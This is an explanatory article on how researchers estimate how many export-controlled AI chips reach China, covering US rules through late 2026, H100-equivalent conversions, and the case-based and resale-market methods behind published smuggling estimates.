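# How export-control evasion is estimated: diverted AI chips, chip efficiency and data center capacity

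## What do the export controls restrict, and what counts as evasion?

Export controls are government rules that require a company to get a license before sending certain goods abroad or handing them to certain buyers. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, mainly to keep those chips out of China. Some reach China anyway, and because nobody has a complete count, researchers estimate the number from indictments, press investigations and other evidence. They then convert the chips into computing power and into the electrical capacity of the data centers that could hold them. These estimates depend first on what the rules prohibited at the time. For example, Nvidia, the largest AI chip designer, could lawfully ship a chip to China in March 2025 that required a license by May.

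### Chips, servers and data centers

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple multiplications and additions at once, and these make up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and the contract manufacturer TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit next to the processor and feed it data. Manufacturers typically mount eight chips in a server, a computer that also holds ordinary processors, memory and network connections. Nvidia also sells larger racks that join 72 chips. A data center is a building full of servers, with the power supply and cooling to run them.

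Developers use this hardware to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers over a huge body of data, and then to run it for users. Larger models and more users require more computing. Chris McGuire, a technology official on President Biden's National Security Council, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that training or running a leading model takes thousands of chips, perhaps hundreds of thousands. A country short of chips can still train models, but they will be fewer, smaller or later.

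### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first chip rules on October 7, 2022. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists nine measures. Those affecting AI chips added advanced chips, and computers containing them, to the list of controlled goods, required licenses for items bound for Chinese supercomputers, and extended US jurisdiction to some chips made in other countries. The extension matters because hardly any of these chips are made in the US. BIS gave military uses as its main reason for the rules and also cited surveillance and human rights abuses.

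The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so designers could keep selling fast chips by lowering the exchange speed. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the exchange-speed test. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the new thresholds use total processing performance (TPP), a measure of raw speed, and performance density, roughly TPP per unit of chip area. The density threshold is meant to stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many smaller chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the license requirement to more countries of concern and to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a license too,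 which BIS would presumptively refuse.

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for these chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A buyer in Malaysia with no Chinese parent could therefore import restricted chips without a license, but Chinese-owned buyers still needed one. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licenses for sales to Chinese-owned buyers.

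Nvidia built the H20, a slower chip, to fit under the 2023 thresholds. Commerce imposed a license requirement on it in April 2025, and the US lifted the restriction in July, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. China then restricted H20 imports itself, so legal sales did not simply resume.

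In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), followed on January 15, 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and limited memory speed. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to US customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips first. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists a TPP of 15,832 for the H200 and 36,000 for its successor, the B200, so only the H200 is under the limit.

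The January easing applied only to buyers inside China or Macau. The presumption of denial remained for Chinese companies' data centers anywhere else. ChinaTalk reported in November 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS had returned the applications without acting on them.

BIS put its latest rule on public display on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as stopping companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. (By executive order, the text uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence".) According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing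 Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule does the following:

- **Rented compute.** A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center abroad that it knows will give Chinese companies "significant" computing power. The threshold is 12 million TPP, which the National Law Review translates into 758 H100s or 334 B200s. Data centers already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.
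- **Transshipment countries.** Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license for advanced chips, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.
- **Foreign chip factories.** BIS presumes that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless the factory can show otherwise, a presumption it introduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The new rule leaves factories fewer ways to rebut it when the designer is Chinese.

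Law firms have found provisions in the rule that the official summary does not mention. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. The National Law Review notes that the rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, since chips installed there have never been exported. A Chinese company could therefore still rent computing power from a data center in Virginia. The rule also exempts computing power that serves only "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or videos for users. How much computing power that exemption covers will depend on how BIS interprets it.

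### Four channels

Chinese companies obtain foreign-made computing power through four channels, and each published estimate covers only some of them.

**Legal imports** are chips that the rules allowed at the time of sale, such as H20s before April 2025 or H200s under a license in 2026. Smuggling estimates exclude these chips but use them for comparison. An H20 that entered China without a license in June 2025 counts as smuggled, even though one that entered in March counts as a legal import.

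**Smuggled chips** are restricted chips that someone physically moved into China without a license. Diversion is the earlier step, when a restricted chip leaves its approved supply chain for a forbidden buyer. Not every diverted chip reaches China, so the two totals can differ. Epoch AI estimates only smuggling. Selling smuggled chips is not illegal inside China, which helps estimators because dealers there advertise fairly openly and reporters can talk to them.

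**Rented compute** is computing power that Chinese companies use remotely from data centers outside China, so the chips never enter the country. In ChinaTalk's model, this channel supplies about a fifth of China's AI computing power. Smuggling estimates omit it. Whether it counts as evasion is a legal question. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. On that reading, most renting was legal until November 2026.

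In the preamble to the new rule, BIS now maintains that the 2023 controls already covered data centers where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight quotes the bureau's advice that violators should disclose their violations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable", and no court had ruled on them by early December. An analyst who counts both rented compute and smuggled chips as evasion is therefore taking a side in that dispute.

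**Chinese-designed chips made abroad** come from factories such as TSMC's. Until November 19, 2026, TSMC could make a Chinese-designed chip without a license if its own check found the chip's computing power below the limits, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report. Other orders come from front companies that conceal the real designer. McGuire alleged to ChinaTalk that Chinese firms had illicitly made millions of chips at TSMC. TSMC has since told staff to stop affected orders at 16 nanometres and below, and to look harder at owners, shipping routes and overseas intermediaries.

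Smuggling estimates miss these chips because their evidence concerns finished Nvidia products. ChinaTalk's model does not measure the effect of closing the factory route either. Anyone who totals the output of Chinese chip brands may count these chips as domestic, even if a foreign factory made them. Chips made in Chinese factories lie outside all four channels, but they affect estimates of the smuggled share of China's computing power because they count toward the total.

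### One unit for unequal chips

A count of chips means little when one model is many times faster than another. Analysts therefore convert each chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), with Nvidia's H100 as the unit:

H100e = peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

An 8-bit operation is one multiplication or addition on numbers stored in eight binary digits (bits), a common format for AI work. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of these operations per second. Its total processing performance (TPP) is that speed in trillions multiplied by the number of bits, or 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

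| Chip | Designer | Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions, approximate) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 300 | 0.15 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 620 | 0.3 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 1,520 | 0.77 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1,979 | 1 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 5,000 | 2.5 |

Epoch AI puts China's legal H20 imports before the April 2025 restriction at about 220,000 H100e, which is close to 1.5 million chips at 0.15 H100e each. About 88,000 B200s would provide the same computing power. So an estimator who knows the number of smuggled chips but has to guess the share of each model can be far off on computing power.

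Sources differ on the H100e conversion factor even for a single chip model. The National Law Review gives the B200 a TPP of 36,000, which corresponds to 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 2.3 H100e. Epoch AI's case list works out at about 2.5 H100e per B200, which implies 5,000 trillion. For 100,000 B200s, the difference is over 20,000 H100e, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in these estimates but worth checking before comparing two totals. H100e also ignores memory, networking and electricity use, which become important when converting chip counts into megawatts.

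### Ranges and simulations

Published totals usually come with a 90% interval, the range the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Epoch AI's interval for chips smuggled through the end of 2025 is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, with a median of 660,000.

Estimators mostly obtain such ranges by Monte Carlo simulation: a computer draws each uncertain input at random, calculates a result, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose that public cases account for 100,000 diverted chips, and that the detection rate (the fraction of all diversion that has become publicly known) could equally well be anything from 20% to 50%. Two draws might look like this:

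- Detection rate 25%: 100,000 ÷ 0.25 = 400,000 chips.
- Detection rate 40%: 100,000 ÷ 0.40 = 250,000 chips.

After many thousands of draws, the computer sorts the results and cuts off the lowest and highest 5%. This leaves a range of roughly 206,000 to 465,000 chips, with a median near 286,000. Although the detection rates were spread evenly, the range extends further above the median than below it, because dividing by a small fraction produces very large numbers. Epoch AI's interval is lopsided in the same way.

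The simulation calculates what follows from the estimator's assumptions but doesn't test them. If the true detection rate in this example were 10%, the real total would be a million chips, more than twice the top of the interval, and running more draws would not reveal the mistake.

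## How are diverted chips counted from indictments and press investigations?

Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled H100e blends two separate estimates. One starts from chips on sale inside China. The other, which gets more weight, starts from reported cases of diversion. For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI listed the public allegations, discounted them for accusations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and then scaled the result up for diversion that nobody has noticed:

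smuggled H100e = alleged H100e × share that holds up ÷ detection rate

### The list of cases

Epoch AI's list covers allegations about 2024 and 2025 and leaves out attempts that Epoch AI knew had failed. It includes 1,776 chips that, according to a plea deal, the Houston company Hao Global got into China. It therefore leaves out the chips worth more than $50 million that agents seized in the same investigation, which the US Department of Justice calls Operation Gatekeeper.

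| Alleged case | Chips | H100e | Chip mix assumed | Implied price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | half B200 | $31,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 80% B200 | $34,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | H100 | $25,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 | H100 | $25,000 |
| Eight smaller cases | 13,000 | 12,700 | mostly H100-class | varies |
| Published total | 157,000 | 282,000 | | |

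(The rounded rows don't add up exactly to the published totals. The prices come from dividing Epoch AI's dollar figures by its chip counts.)

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the H100e, so the estimate depends mostly on how one reads those two cases. Most of the allegations are unproven, though Hao Global has pleaded guilty. Aperia, a Singapore cloud company, is a more typical entry. Singapore authorities arrested its chief executive in February 2025 on charges of defrauding server suppliers. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*, the executive has pleaded not guilty and the company denies wrongdoing. Bloomberg traced 22 servers purchased by Aperia to a company in Shanghai. At eight chips per server, that is 176 chips, under 2% of the 10,000 on the list.

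### Supermicro: turning dollars into chips

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people linked to Supermicro, a US server maker, with conspiring to divert its servers to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the charges. A Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. At least $510 million worth allegedly went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Supermicro is not a defendant, and its chief executive maintains that the accused deceived the company. The indictment, case 1:26-cr-00100 in the Southern District of New York, mentions B200, H100 and H200 chips, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted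 AI servers to China* (2026).

Both headline amounts are in dollars, so Epoch AI needed a price and a chip mix. Its table implies $25,000 for an H100. An average of $31,250 across the Supermicro chips, half of them B200s, then implies about $37,500 for a B200. The conversion runs as follows:

- $2.5 billion ÷ $31,250 = 80,000 chips.
- 40,000 B200s × 2.53 H100e = 101,000 H100e.
- 40,000 H100s and H200s × 1 H100e = 40,000 H100e.
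- Total: 141,000 H100e.

An H200 counts the same as an H100 because the two have the same 8-bit speed.

The chip mix affects the estimate because a B200 delivers more computing per dollar. The $2.5 billion would have bought 100,000 chips (100,000 H100e) if spent entirely on H100s and H200s, or 67,000 chips (168,000 H100e) if spent entirely on B200s. The half-and-half assumption reflects Epoch AI's view that the scheme began with older chips and moved to B200s once Nvidia could supply them. Fortune (2026) quotes a message in the indictment in which one defendant offers to ship "all your 512 x B200 by Feb". This is direct evidence that the scheme involved B200s, but it doesn't show their share of the total.

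Prices are easier to check, because several other deals are public. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters report, lists orders by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips. For prices inside China there is a Financial Times investigation, which PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* retells. It found B200 systems selling for about $489,000, roughly 50% above the US price. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) gives the price of a large data center project. Assuming eight chips to a server and 72 to a rack, these deals work out as follows:

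| Deal | Chip | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by Epoch AI's table | H100 | $25,000 |
| Megaspeed order: 2,362 servers for $578 million | H100 | $30,600 |
| Implied by Epoch AI's table | B200 | $37,500 |
| Typical US price, from the Financial Times figures | B200 | $40,800 |
| Black-market price in China | B200 | $61,100 |
| Megaspeed order: 249 racks for $804 million | GB300 | $44,800 |
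| ByteDance project: 36,000 chips for over $2.5 billion | B200 | $69,000 |

The GB300 belongs to the same Blackwell generation as the B200 but is newer. Epoch AI's prices are at the low end. At $30,600 for the older chips and $40,800 for B200s, $2.5 billion buys about 70,000 chips, or 124,000 H100e, which is 12% less than Epoch AI's figure. Using the ByteDance price would cut the count by more than half, but that price presumably covers networking and other equipment as well as the chips, so it is a poor guide to what a server maker charges.

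The price used to convert dollars into chips also has to match the type of sale. Epoch AI notes that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The $2.5 billion is what Company-1 paid Supermicro, so the manufacturer's price is the right divisor. Dividing a figure for black-market sales by that price would give up to twice as many chips as were actually sold.

Epoch AI estimates that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China, or about 70,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The lower end comes from one sentence in the indictment, in which prosecutors wrote that Company-1 could not store or use so many servers and that "most of the servers it ordered" went to China through brokers. Since "most" means more than half, the lower end is half of the $2.5 billion total.

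A stricter count could include only the $510 million that prosecutors explicitly say went to China, which is how GZERO Media reports the case. Using Epoch AI's prices and chip mix, that amount gives about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the full figure. This is almost certainly too low for the whole scheme because it covers only a few weeks out of two years and only servers assembled in the United States.

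### Megaspeed: subtracting what inspectors found

There is no indictment for Megaspeed. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, since its founding in 2023. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) attributes the count to customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia. Nvidia staff had cataloged servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treated the difference, 50,000 chips, as the most that could have gone to China.

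It then assumed that 80% of the missing chips were B200s, which gives 111,000 H100e. According to a Crypto News Navigator repost of Bloomberg's findings, more than half of the imports were Blackwells, but the inspectors saw only a few thousand of them.

These numbers don't quite fit together. If more than half of the 136,000 chips in the customs data were Blackwells, there were more than 68,000 of them. If inspectors saw only a few thousand, over 60,000 were missing, which is more than the entire gap of 50,000. The inspectors must then have counted about 80,000 older chips, but the customs data include fewer than 68,000. Either the customs data missed some older chips or the two counts cover different periods.

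Timing could explain part of the gap. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s in November 2025, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the middle of that month, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything in place. If the checks came before the delivery, those chips would look missing only because they had not yet arrived, and the unexplained gap would shrink to about 32,000.

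Epoch AI modeled the Megaspeed case as anywhere from 0 to 50,000 diverted chips, a proportionally wider range than it used for Supermicro, because press reports are weaker evidence than an indictment. The number could be zero. Megaspeed denies any diversion, and in December 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware, though it did not say how many chips were there.

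Other evidence makes a count of zero harder to accept. Stanciuc reports that two of the eight data center operators Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Site counts can also be too high. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replica servers for inspectors. Epoch AI believes the buyer in that case, Company-1, is a different company from Megaspeed. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* supports this, naming the buyer as Bangkok-based OBON. If Company-1 and Megaspeed were the same firm, the list would count some chips twice.

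### One calculation by hand

Epoch AI's model is a Monte Carlo simulation, but a simple hand calculation can illustrate its central case.

Take the middle of the range for each of the two large cases and leave the rest as they are:

- Supermicro: 75% of 141,000 = 105,750 H100e.
- Megaspeed: 50% of 111,000 = 55,500 H100e.
- All other cases: about 30,000 H100e.
- Total: about 191,000 H100e.

Epoch AI applies a further discount to the whole list, in case the reporting is wrong in ways that the case ranges miss. It puts this accuracy factor at 80%, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. That leaves 191,000 × 0.8 = 153,000 H100e. Dividing by the detection rate gives the total:

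| Detection rate | Smuggled H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's published estimate is 530,000 diverted H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the hand calculation gives results close to both ends of that interval, so most of the uncertainty comes from that input.

At a detection rate of 25%, each alleged H100e adds 3.2 H100e to the total (0.8 ÷ 0.25). The estimate of 610,000 falls to about 430,000 if Megaspeed diverted nothing and rises to about 790,000 if all 50,000 chips went to China. A court finding on this one company could therefore move the total by about 180,000 H100e in either direction, more than the whole alleged Supermicro scheme.

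### How much diversion goes unnoticed?

A detection rate of 25% means that for every H100e in a public case that holds up, three more reached China unreported. In the hand calculation, the unreported chips come to about 460,000 H100e, worth about $8 billion at Epoch AI's prices. Diverting that many would take more than three further schemes the size of Supermicro's. Readers who find this implausible have reason to assume a higher detection rate, which gives a lower total.

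Epoch AI has no direct measurement of how often chip diversion is detected, so it looked at other hidden offenses, citing detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these closer to chip diversion than drug smuggling is, because diversion involves financial fraud. The comparison makes some sense, since someone who diverts servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars needs invoices, bank transfers and false statements about the buyer, which investigators can find years later.

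A detection rate for corporate fraud may describe the share of guilty companies that are caught, with each company counted once, but the diversion model needs the share of diverted computing power that is detected. If large schemes are easier to spot than small ones, the share of H100e detected will be higher than the share of schemes detected. The list of detected cases suggests this, since two cases make up nearly all of its H100e, but it can't show how large the undetected cases are.

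Epoch AI also argues that detecting diversion is easier than intercepting it. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can uncover earlier shipments that customs missed. In the Supermicro case, for example, prosecutors worked back to purchases made in 2024. This implies that the detection rate depends on when it is measured. Cases can take years to surface, and Epoch AI notes the long gap between the government's hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 and the indictment. In April 2026, investigators had had much less time to uncover shipments from late 2025 than shipments from early 2024. Using a single rate for both years probably overstates detection for 2025, when the estimated volumes were larger, and so makes the total too low.

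*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, an analysis by Harithas published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also suggests a low rate. Harithas identifies 11 possible smuggling tactics and concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, because analysts underrate how well the tactics work together. This is a reason to lean toward the lower half of Epoch AI's range, but Harithas doesn't estimate the rate.

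Epoch AI's report gives two different 90% intervals for the detection rate. The main text has 10–80%, with a median of 25%, while a note has 10–60%, with a median of 24.5%. The note's figures fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. The median of such a distribution is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends, and √(0.10 × 0.60) = 0.245. For 10–80%, the same formula gives 28%, not the 25% in the main text.

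The published results fit a detection rate of 10–80% better than the 10–60% given in the note. With a detection rate of 28%, the hand calculation gives 540,000 H100e, close to the published 530,000. If the Supermicro and Megaspeed figures are equally likely to lie anywhere in their ranges, and the accuracy factor varies as Epoch AI describes, then 10–80% gives a 90% interval of roughly 180,000 to 1.6 million, the same as the published one. Under the same assumptions, 10–60% would give a median of about 620,000 and an interval of roughly 230,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI therefore probably ran the model with 10–80%, although this is only an inference from the arithmetic.

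### Cases since April 2026

Several new cases have come to light since Epoch AI published its April estimate, and it isn't obvious how to add them. Suppose prosecutors uncover 10,000 H100e that reached China in 2024. Adding them to the list with the detection rate fixed at 25% raises the total by 32,000. But those chips were already in China, and the estimate already allowed for undetected shipments. A discovery like this should mainly raise the assumed detection rate, and should raise the total only if old cases keep surfacing faster than that rate implies.

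On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on a charge of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The alleged scheme ran from 2023 to 2024 (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026), so the public learned of it about two years later.

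Kovar also reports one order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 per server. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or 8,500 chips if each server held eight. Epoch AI's figure of $25,000 per H100 would give 12,000 chips. Either estimate would make this one of the four largest cases on the list, though far smaller than the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases.

In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged a group that included managers at the Taiwan branches of international companies with illegally selling Supermicro servers to buyers in China. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight defendants, while Stan's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (2026) reports nine. Stan also reports that the scheme involved 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China.

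Only the 74 servers that allegedly arrived would belong on Epoch AI's list. At eight chips each, and counting a B300 like a B200, they hold about 590 chips, or 1,500 H100e, which would barely change the total. The case also shows how a chip count inferred from a dollar value can be wrong. GZERO Media values the 74 servers at roughly $40 million, or $68,000 per chip. Dividing that value by Epoch AI's $37,500 per chip would give nearly 1,100 chips, almost twice the number in the servers. Planned and delivered amounts can also differ greatly, since only 57% of the planned servers allegedly arrived.

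The reported size of Megaspeed's purchases has grown from the $4.6 billion of imports behind Epoch AI's figure to at least $7.5 billion, according to ChinaTalk. At $34,000 per chip, $7.5 billion would buy around 220,000 chips. Subtracting the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found would not show how many are missing, because the site count dates from 2025 and some of the later purchases may since have gone into data centers. The Reuters records add up to $13.3 billion, but this sum includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, and Reuters could not establish which deals went through.

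Megaspeed appears to have bought some of the chips to rent to Alibaba. It ordered 249 racks of GB300s in July 2025. At 72 chips per rack and 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second per chip (half the 8-bit speed), each rack provides 180 petaflops, or 180 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The 249 racks provide 44,820 petaflops, exactly the capacity in a $1.1 billion agreement between Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, with delivery due by the end of February 2026. The 17,544 GB300s that arrived in Malaysia in November 2025 are 98% of what 249 racks would hold. If all three records concern the same hardware, these chips would count as rented compute and not as smuggled chips.

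Zhao, Wee and colleagues report in *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* that nearly 400 restricted servers ended up at companies in China with ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and that 28 of them held Blackwell chips. At eight chips each, the servers held about 3,200 chips, or about 3,500 H100e. But Supermicro and Gigabyte made these servers, and Epoch AI understands that Megaspeed bought from Nvidia and from Aivres, a California server maker. The servers may have come through another channel, possibly one already on the list.

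Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the US government had confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed but had not announced charges. The Commerce Department has since put the company on its trade blacklist, citing a risk of diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. None of this establishes how many chips went to China, so a range that starts at zero is still defensible, though the middle of the range now looks more likely than the bottom.

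The largest new dollar figure, and the hardest to use, comes from Aivres, a subsidiary of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America’s best AI chips*, a New York Times investigation in The Indian Express, reports that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion worth of technology from the United States to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips and related equipment. At Epoch AI's B200 price, $3 billion would buy 80,000 chips, or about 200,000 H100e, which is more than in the alleged Supermicro scheme.

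Much of that hardware went to data centers that serve Chinese companies remotely, and International Business Times UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* notes that the trade records do not show illegal transfers to China. However, The New York Times found that a Malaysian manufacturer supplied by Inspur's network was sending unlabeled, high-priced servers to China. Only those shipments would count as diverted chips, and Epoch AI's method cannot be applied to them without a figure to convert.

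The Aivres and Megaspeed cases also overlap. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary recorded large orders with Aivres totaling about $2.5 billion. If Aivres delivered them, they make up nearly half of its exports to the region, and treating the two companies as separate cases would count those chips twice.

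## How is smuggling estimated from the resale market inside China?

The diversion estimate depends on a detection rate that nobody has measured. Estimators can avoid that rate by starting from the other end, with the dealers who sell restricted chips inside China. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, did this for 2024. They wrote the working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI later built on their model. The method starts with one multiplication:

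chips sold per year = number of vendors × chips sold per vendor per year

A vendor is any dealer or broker who sells restricted chips to buyers in China. Estimates based on resale include an allowance for chips that reach their users without passing through a vendor. Epoch AI treats every smuggled chip as both diverted and resold, so the resale and diversion methods estimate the same total, and adding their results would count chips twice.

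### What reporters found

In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they claimed were Nvidia chips, and its reporters were in direct contact with 25 of them. According to Semafor's summary, buyers could usually get the chips within weeks, and some sellers offered eight-chip servers for around $300,000. Many sellers had only dozens of chips a month, which Semafor described as too few for a tech giant but possibly enough for a start-up or small research institution.

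The New York Times reported bigger orders a month later. Traders in Shenzhen, the electronics hub next to Hong Kong, told its reporters that customers often ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. One trader showed evidence of a shipment of more than 2,000 chips, worth $103 million, from Hong Kong to mainland China that April, according to The Decoder.

Some of the chips might not be what the sellers claim. Ana Swanson, one of the Times reporters, said in Marketplace's *Inside China's "superchip" black market* (2024) that experts had told her counterfeiting such advanced products on this scale would be very difficult, but that some of the chips might be refurbished older ones. Refurbished chips would inflate a smuggling estimate if they entered China before the October 2022 controls. That is possible for the A100, which Chinese firms could have stockpiled, but not for the H100, which Nvidia launched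 in March 2023.

### The 2024 calculation

Grunewald and Fist started from the Journal's 70 or so sellers, which roughly matched their own count from online searches. They assumed the true number could be half or double that, which gave a 90% interval of 38 to 150 sellers. It could be lower because some sellers have nothing to sell and others run several storefronts, or higher because the largest dealers may not advertise at all.

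Sales per vendor are harder to estimate. Press reports averaged about 200 chips per vendor per year, or 17 a month, and Grunewald and Fist used this as the bottom of their range. They set the top at 1,000 a month because some reports described regular orders in the hundreds and single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Reporters are more likely to hear about big orders, which makes the typical vendor look larger than it is, but the most professional smugglers may avoid reporters.

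With ranges this wide, the sensible midpoint is the square root of the product of the two ends, as with the detection rate:

- Vendors: √(38 × 150) ≈ 75.5.
- Chips per vendor per year: √(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,565.
- Total: 75.5 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000 chips.

The next table repeats the multiplication for the ends of both ranges.

| | 204 chips per vendor | 1,565 chips per vendor | 12,000 chips per vendor |
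|---|---|---|---|
| 38 vendors | 7,800 | 59,000 | 456,000 |
| 75.5 vendors | 15,400 | 118,000 | 906,000 |
| 150 vendors | 30,600 | 235,000 | 1,800,000 |

The top-left and bottom-right corners are about 15 times smaller and 15 times larger than the center, but the low corner is only 110,000 chips below it, while the high corner is almost 1.7 million above. This is why multiplying two skewed quantities gives a long upper tail. Each input already stretches further upward than downward, and when both are high, the product is very large.

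A Monte Carlo simulation gives a narrower range than multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends, because both inputs rarely reach their extremes in the same draw. If both inputs are lognormal and the sales range is a 95% interval, as Epoch AI treats it, the product has a 90% interval of roughly 19,000 to 750,000 chips. Most of that width comes from sales per vendor. If the number of vendors were known to be exactly 75, the interval would still run from about 21,000 to 650,000. Accurate accounts from one vendor would therefore help much more than another count of stalls in the Shenzhen markets.

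### Chips that bypass the vendors

Grunewald and Fist added a second pathway to cover purchases outside the vendor market. In this pathway, smugglers run real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia as fronts, which buy directly from server makers or chip makers and send part of their purchases to China. The estimate assumes 1 to 10 such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips and diverting 40% to 99% of them. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about 63,000 chips.

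Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance that only the vendor pathway mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both pathways did, and about a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. A hand calculation that blends the two pathways with these weights and treats all the inputs as lognormal gives a median of about 135,000 chips and a 90% interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Grunewald and Fist published a median of around 140,000 and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI quotes their 90% interval as 20,000 to 800,000, so the hand calculation seems to capture how their model works.

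The 20% weight now looks low. Epoch AI lists the alleged Supermicro scheme as diversion by a cloud company, and prosecutors say the scheme's first purchases were in 2024. If the allegations are true, the cloud pathway was active that year. If both pathways are treated as certain, the median would be a little over 210,000 chips.

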